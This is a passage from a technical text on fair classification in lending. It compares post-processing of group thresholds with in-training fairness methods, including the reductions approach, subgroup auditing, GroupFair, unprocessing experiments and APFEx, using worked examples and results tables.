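Tightening the tolerance from 20 points to 10 lowers accuracy by 0.75 points, and tightening it from 10 to 0 lowers accuracy by another 1.25. For demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, each tightening lowers accuracy at least as much as any earlier tightening of the same size. This is because the lender could toss a coin for each applicant to choose between the rule for 20 points and the rule for 0. The gap would then be at most 10 points and the accuracy would be the average of the two, so the best rule for 10 points must be at least that accurate.

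The figures for each group are more useful for choosing a tolerance than the bend in the accuracy curve. A smooth curve has no natural stopping point, and the apparent bend moves when someone rescales the axes. Among creditworthy applicants, the lender refuses minority women most often when there is no limit on the gap in approval rates, and majority men most often when the tolerance is 0. A lender that wants equal approval rates but also cares about creditworthy applicants has a good reason to stop at about 5 points, which it would not see from the overall accuracy.

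Reporting accuracy for each group isn't enough either, because the same drop in accuracy can come from different errors. When the tolerance goes from no limit to 0, accuracy falls from 67% to 62.5% for both majority men and minority women. But 43 creditworthy majority men lose their loans, while 32 more creditworthy minority women get loans, along with 43 more minority women who will default. The lender should therefore report both kinds of error for every group.

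Several considerations narrow the range before the lender looks at the costs:

- The tolerance should exceed the sampling error, as Hsu and colleagues advise.
- A legal or policy standard may set an upper limit. If the best-treated group has an approval rate of 60%, the 80 percent rule allows a gap of 12 points.
- Each group may need a minimum TPR, to prevent the lender from reaching equality by refusing almost everyone.

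Within that range, the lender has to decide how many more wrong decisions to accept for a smaller gap. In the example, reducing the gap from 10 points to 5 means about 6 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants, and reducing it from 5 to 0 means about 7 more. The lender should count wrongly refused loans separately from approved loans that end in default, because the consequences differ.

With several criteria, the curve becomes a surface. Hsu and colleagues tried seven tolerances for each of three criteria, 343 combinations in all, and discarded every solution that another one beat on every measure. The remaining solutions show how much accuracy is lost by tightening each criterion. From one starting point on insurance data, cutting the predictive parity gap from 0.0123 to 0.0067 lowered the AUC from 0.7434 to 0.7422 if the other gaps could not grow. If the demographic parity gap could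 rise from 0.0123 to 0.0152, the same improvement did not lower the AUC. A lender can use these results to loosen the criterion it cares about least, whereas the automatic adjustment by Jiang and Dobriban loosens all of them equally.

The lender should draw the curve on data set aside for choosing the tolerance, because using the test data would again turn them into fitting data.

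## Comparison with building fairness into training

If adjusting a finished model loses too much accuracy, a lender can train a new one with an in-training constraint, which makes the fairness requirement part of the training objective. Whether this helps depends mostly on the original scores. If they are close to the true probabilities, retraining is unlikely to do much better than separate thresholds for each group. If the original model discarded information needed for a fair decision, adjusting its outputs can't recover it.

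### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turned fair training into a series of ordinary training runs. Any learning algorithm will do, as long as it accepts a weight for each training example. For demographic parity, the method adds a charge for approving people in groups with too many approvals and gives a discount in groups with too few. The charge for group a is

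$$\delta_a=\frac{\lambda_a}{p_a}-\sum_b\lambda_b$$

where $\lambda_a$ is a price on the group's gap and $p_a$ is its share of applicants. If the lender wants fairness by sex and, separately, by ethnicity, it can add the charges for the two attributes. Suppose they are 0.10 for men, −0.10 for women, 0.20 for the ethnic majority and −0.20 for the minority.

| | Majority men | Majority women | Minority men | Minority women |
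|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total charge for an approval | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Weight of an applicant who repaid | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Weight of an applicant who defaulted | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Resulting threshold | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

An ordinary mistake has a penalty of 1, and approving a majority man adds a penalty of 0.30. For a majority man who would repay, refusal has a penalty of 1 and approval has a penalty of 0.30, so his weight is the difference, 0.70. For a majority man who would default, approval has a penalty of 1.30 and refusal has none, so his weight is 1.30. If an added penalty rises above 1, the method flips labels and treats some people who repaid as people to refuse.

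With these weights, approving an applicant whose probability of repaying is η has an expected loss of 1 − η + δ, and refusing has an expected loss of η, so approval is better if η is above (1 + δ)/2. These are the thresholds from the earlier example, in which the lender shifted them by sex and by ethnicity. A flexible model that takes both attributes as inputs will therefore learn from the weights what post-processing achieves by moving thresholds.

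The right prices are unknown at the start, so the method treats the problem as a game between two players. One trains classifiers and the other sets prices:

1. Train a classifier on data weighted according to the current prices.
2. Measure each group's gap. Raise the prices of gaps that exceed the tolerance, by more for larger gaps, and lower the others.
3. Repeat until neither player could gain much by changing its average choice. For the price setter, the best change would be to put its whole budget on the worst violation.
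4. Keep the classifiers from all rounds, and pick one at random for each new applicant.

The method limits the sum of the penalty weights on fairness violations to B. A larger B enforces the requirement more strictly but needs more rounds. If the method stops when neither player can gain more than ν by changing strategy, the gaps in the training data exceed the tolerance by at most (1 + 2ν)/B, which is about 2 percentage points for B = 50 and ν = 0.01. With four groups, the method is proven to finish within about 900 million rounds, a bound too large to be useful in practice. But the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from four groups to 40 only doubles it.

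A lender that doesn't want a random mixture of classifiers can search a grid of weights on the fairness constraints and keep the best single classifier. With four groups, however, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, and Agarwal and colleagues consider both searches too computationally demanding. Their method can't enforce predictive parity, because that criterion compares people who received the same prediction, and those people change with each new classifier.

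In tests on four datasets, including Adult with four combinations of sex and race, the reductions method generally matched or beat the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. Post-processing removed the disparity but sometimes led to more errors. The comparison was somewhat uneven because post-processing aimed for exact equality, while the reductions method could leave a small disparity, which usually reduces accuracy less.

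### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

The reductions method needs a list of groups. Kearns and colleagues replaced the list with a search. In their version, the player that sets the penalties for unfairness acts as an auditor and looks for the worst-treated subgroup in each round.

The search works because if a group gets false positives unusually often, membership of the group helps to predict who gets one. To check a lender's false positive rates, the auditor takes everyone who defaulted, notes each person's current chance of approval, and fits a simple model that predicts this chance from the protected attributes alone. The people for whom the model predicts an unusually high or low chance form the suspect group.

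The next classifier is then penalized for that group's gap. Suppose the group contains 20% of all defaulters, gets too many loans, and has an average penalty weight of 0.5 over the rounds so far. Approving a defaulter in the group now adds 1.4 to the classifier's loss instead of 1, and approving any other defaulter adds 0.9. Each side responds to the average of the other's earlier choices, and the final classifier is a random mixture, as in the reductions method.

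Kearns and colleagues tested this on records of 1,994 American communities, predicting which were in the top 30% for violent crime. A group could be any set of communities defined by applying a cut-off to a weighted sum of the 18 protected attributes. Most runs had stabilized after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The best trade-offs ranged from an error rate of about 21% with no measured unfairness to about 12% with an unfairness of 0.025. Predicting low crime everywhere would give an error rate of 30%. The unfairness measure multiplies a group's gap in false positive rate by the share of all records that are low-crime communities in that group, so 0.025 corresponds to a 10-point gap for a group where that share is a quarter.

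Full fairness thus removed about half of the accuracy the model had added. All these figures come from the training data, so they do not measure how well the fairness would hold on other data. The experiment also used a simpler algorithm than the one with a proven limit on running time.

The search for groups can run separately from training. The auditor needs only decisions, outcomes and protected attributes, so a hospital could run the search on a vendor's model and add the groups it finds to the list for post-processing.

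### Retraining compared with moving thresholds

Yang and colleagues' GroupFair algorithm for overlapping groups has one version that uses post-processing and another that builds fairness into training, which makes the two approaches unusually easy to compare. In each round, GroupFair updates the penalties for violating the fairness constraints, then finds the best classifier under those penalties. The two versions differ in how they find this classifier.

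The retraining version trains a new classifier on weighted data, much as the reductions method does. The plug-in version trains one ordinary model to estimate probabilities, then puts them into the formula for the best classifier. At a total charge of 0.30, for example, it approves applicants whose estimated probability of repaying is above 0.65. Later rounds change only the charges and therefore the thresholds. The plug-in version counts as post-processing because the base model never changes, even though the repeated rounds look like training. It requires each applicant's protected attributes, and its final rule is a mixture of the rules from all rounds.

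Yang and colleagues tested demographic parity on four datasets with two-valued attributes. These are average fitting times in seconds:

| | Retraining | Plug-in | Subgroup search of Kearns and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attribute by attribute** | | | |
| Communities and Crime | 107.0 | 11.0 | |
| Adult | 212.9 | 10.5 | |
| German credit | 16.5 | 6.3 | |
| Law school | 13.4 | 8.8 | |
| **Every subset of the attributes** | | | |
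| Adult | 817.0 | 699.8 | 2,213.7 |
| German credit | 40.4 | 13.0 | 821.5 |
| Law school | 49.4 | 17.7 | 1,674.4 |

On Adult, the plug-in version was 20 times as fast as retraining when the requirement applied to each attribute separately, but took only 14% less time when the requirement applied to every subgroup. One likely reason is that both must calculate every subgroup's approval rate in every round, and this step takes equally long in either version. The paper describes both versions as one to two orders of magnitude faster than the subgroup search. That holds for German credit and Law school, but on Adult they were only about three times as fast as the search.

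The two versions had similar accuracy for a given disparity. In the attribute-by-attribute test, both did much better than training with a simple penalty on the differences between groups' average predictions. But the plug-in version exceeded the fairness limit more often on test data, so a lender that chooses it for speed should still check the result on held-out data.

### Practical differences

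| | Post-processing | Reductions method |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The model's scores or decisions | Training data, and control over training |
| Protected attributes at decision time | Needed, unless the rule is attribute-blind | Not needed |
| Extra computing time | A few seconds for a typical linear program | Often 10 to 100 times as long as training one model |
| New tolerance | Refit the adjustment | Train again |
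| What the lender deploys | One model and an adjustment | A random mixture of models |

In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues could present their reductions method as having a clear advantage over post-processing because it didn't need protected attributes at decision time. Blind post-processing rules such as LinearPost, which don't need them either, have since removed much of that advantage, but they require a separate model to predict people's groups. The reductions method instead measures every gap using the attributes recorded in the training data, so a poor group predictor can't cause it to miss a disparity there.

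In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) measured the computing times of several fairness methods applied to gradient-boosted trees. Among the in-training methods, the reductions method took one to two orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training, while FairGBM, which builds the fairness constraint into the boosting algorithm, added relatively little time.

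The difference grows when the lender wants to compare several tolerances. To compare ten, the lender needs ten long training runs with the reductions method, whereas with post-processing it trains one model and solves ten small problems. Post-processing also gets the lender closer to the tolerance it asked for. In the experiments by Cruz and Hardt, models trained with fairness constraints varied widely in how well they met those constraints.

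### When adjusting afterwards fails

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases in which post-processing does no better than guessing although a good fair classifier exists. In a lending version of one case, 1,000 applicants would repay and 1,000 would default. Group membership matches the outcome for 95% of applicants, and having a steady job matches it for 90%.

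| | Group 1, steady job | Group 1, no steady job | Group 2, steady job | Group 2, no steady job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 855 | 95 | 45 | 5 |
| Would default | 5 | 45 | 95 | 855 |
| Probability of repaying | 99% | 68% | 32% | 1% |
| Most accurate decision | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Decision based on the job | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |

The most accurate classifier approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2, with an error rate of 5%. It ignores the job because group membership is the stronger signal whenever the two disagree. The lender now wants equalized odds but can see only the group and the yes-or-no prediction, which carry the same information. The lender can therefore only choose a chance of approval for each group. Equalized odds requires these chances to be equal, so half of the decisions will be wrong.

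Approving everyone with a steady job would have worked much better. It gives both groups a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, so its error rate is only 10%. Training with a fairness constraint would find this rule.

The failure depends on the base classifier returning only yes or no. If it returned the probabilities in the table, the lender could approve exactly the people with steady jobs by setting a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 2, and would reach the same 10%. The example is therefore a strong reason to get scores from a vendor, but only weak evidence against post-processing in general.

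Another of their examples is harder to dismiss because the model does return a score. The model must be simple and may use only one feature. Ordinary training picks group membership, so the score contains no information about the job, and no choice of thresholds can recover that information. With the figures above, post-processing leaves a mean squared error of 0.25, the same as giving everyone a score of 0.5. The best fair model of the same kind has an error of at most 0.09. This result depends on the limit on the model, which keeps its scores far from the true probabilities. Many lenders use simple scorecards, although few are as simple as this one.

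Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing is nearly optimal when the scores are close to the best possible ones. Woodworth and colleagues accept and extend this result, but object that nobody can learn perfect scores from a limited sample. A lender may not need perfect scores, however, since Globus-Harris and colleagues showed that suitably multicalibrated scores are enough to compete with the best fair model in a chosen class. Both sides agree on the mathematics but dispute whether models trained on real data produce good enough scores.

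### An experiment with 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt compared post-processing with building fairness into training, using equalized odds as the fairness criterion. They argued that earlier comparisons had made post-processing look worse than it was, because the methods being compared had different underlying models and usually only post-processing was required to equalize error rates exactly.

Their remedy, unprocessing, is post-processing in reverse. It takes a model trained to be fair and chooses each group's threshold for accuracy alone. This shows how accurate the model's scores would be without a fairness requirement, so researchers can compare it with ordinary models. The procedure for each dataset was:

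1. Train 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method (including none) with 50 random settings each.
2. Unprocess all of them on validation data.
3. Pick the model with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
4. Post-process that one model to a range of tolerances, in steps of 1 point, and compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

The researchers trained 11,000 models in 11 scenarios. Five of the six datasets came from an American census survey and had 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. The sixth, from the medical survey MEPS, had 49,075 records. In every scenario, the single post-processed model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within the 95% confidence intervals.

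This is strong evidence that in-training constraints add little on large tabular datasets, but it doesn't mean that training methods are useless. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model used a fairness method. Two of these models were trained on data from which correlations with race had been removed, and the third used the grid-search version of the reductions method. Cruz and Hardt conclude that such methods helped by producing more accurate scores. One possible reason is that some of them use far more computing power.

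The result is also about the best of 1,000 models, whereas a hospital that adjusts a vendor's mediocre model has only that model to work with. A model the hospital trained itself, with or without fairness constraints, might do better.

The experiment gives only indirect evidence about handling several protected attributes, because race was the only one it tested, with four groups in the main census tests and three in MEPS. Forty combinations of sex, race and age would pose the same mathematical problem, but the groups would be much smaller and the thresholds less reliable. The method also uses each person's race when it makes a decision, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is better for a lender that isn't allowed to use race.

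Post-processing is more likely to fall short on smaller datasets. The confidence intervals on MEPS were wide, and Cruz and Hardt say that scores from small datasets may be further from optimal. They left out COMPAS because of known problems with its data. Yang, Huang and Chang found in 2025 that building their formula into training often did better than post-processing, mainly on COMPAS, which has about 5,000 people and four combinations of sex and race. The two findings are compatible, since good scores are harder to learn from 5,000 records than from a million.

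### A recent method for combinations of attributes

*APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) directly targets combinations of attributes during training. It uses gradient descent to reduce prediction error and the gaps between groups at the same time. Because counts of yes-or-no decisions change in jumps, the method replaces them with smooth approximations. It searches for changes to the model that improve every objective at once, gives more weight to any objective that lags behind, and tries random weights if progress stops.

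The paper reports perfect fairness on four of five datasets. The table shows accuracy for ordinary training and two versions of the method, and the largest gap in positive prediction rate between combinations of attributes.

| | Ordinary training | Trained for equal positive rates | Trained for equal positive rates and TPRs | Largest gap, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.3% | 76.0% | 76.1% | 0 |
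| COMPAS | 65.1% | 45.8% | 54.2% | 0 |
| German credit | 77.2% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 0 |
| Heart disease | 82.2% | 42.4% | 57.6% | 0 |
| CelebA photographs | 85.9% | 84.5% | 84.9% | 3.0 and 2.5 points |

The zeros almost certainly come from giving everyone the same prediction. On COMPAS and on the heart data, the accuracies of the two versions add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one version always predicted "yes" and the other always "no". On Adult, about 76% of people earn $50,000 or less, so predicting "no" for everyone would give the reported accuracy.

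The result on CelebA is more convincing. The task was to recognise smiles, with gender and hair colour as the protected attributes. The version trained for both criteria lost one point of accuracy, and its TPRs were within 0.6 points of each other across the combinations of attributes. Constant predictions would also equalise TPRs, but they couldn't reach this version's 84.9% accuracy.

Mondal and colleagues left post-processing out of their tests because it doesn't put fairness constraints into training, so the tests can't show whether their method is better than post-processing. But they reasonably argue that adjusting outputs can't repair a model whose learned features already contain the bias. Their argument matters most for images and text, where a network learns its own features, and Cruz and Hardt tested neither. In the earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, retraining a network's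 last two layers reduced errors for dark-skinned women more than correcting its outputs did, though the retraining used no fairness constraint.

### Choosing and combining

Post-processing is the better starting point for a lender with a large table of past cases, a flexible model and permission to use protected attributes in decisions. It is also better when the fairness requirement is likely to change. It may be the only option for a hospital that uses a vendor's model or a company that uses a closed language model.

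An in-training constraint can help more when the model must be simple, because the choice of features is then important and only training can change it. It is also worth trying on small datasets, on images and text, and where the lender is not allowed to read protected attributes and can't predict them well. None of these conditions guarantees that it will outperform post-processing. On a small dataset, for example, the training method also has less data to estimate each group's gap.

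Woodworth and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case for combining the approaches. They prove that training with a fairness constraint alone does not make the best use of a limited sample. They instead train an approximately fair classifier on half the data, then use the other half to post-process it and reduce the remaining disparity. With two groups and yes-or-no predictions, post-processing sets only four probabilities, so it is far less prone to overfitting than training a whole model.

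Splitting the data again leaves few records from small groups for each step. A lender with many intersections of protected attributes may therefore do better to use most of the data for training and let similar groups share a threshold.

Training with a constraint could also discard information that the later adjustment needs, and unprocessing can test for this. When Cruz and Hardt unprocessed constrained models on the census income data, most reached about the same accuracy as ordinary models, so they had lost little information. A lender can run the same test by training some models with constraints and some without, then comparing their accuracy after unprocessing. If it is allowed to use separate thresholds, it can then post-process whichever model has the best scores. Otherwise, it should compare the constrained models with a blind adjustment of the ordinary one, at the same tolerance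 and on the same held-out data.
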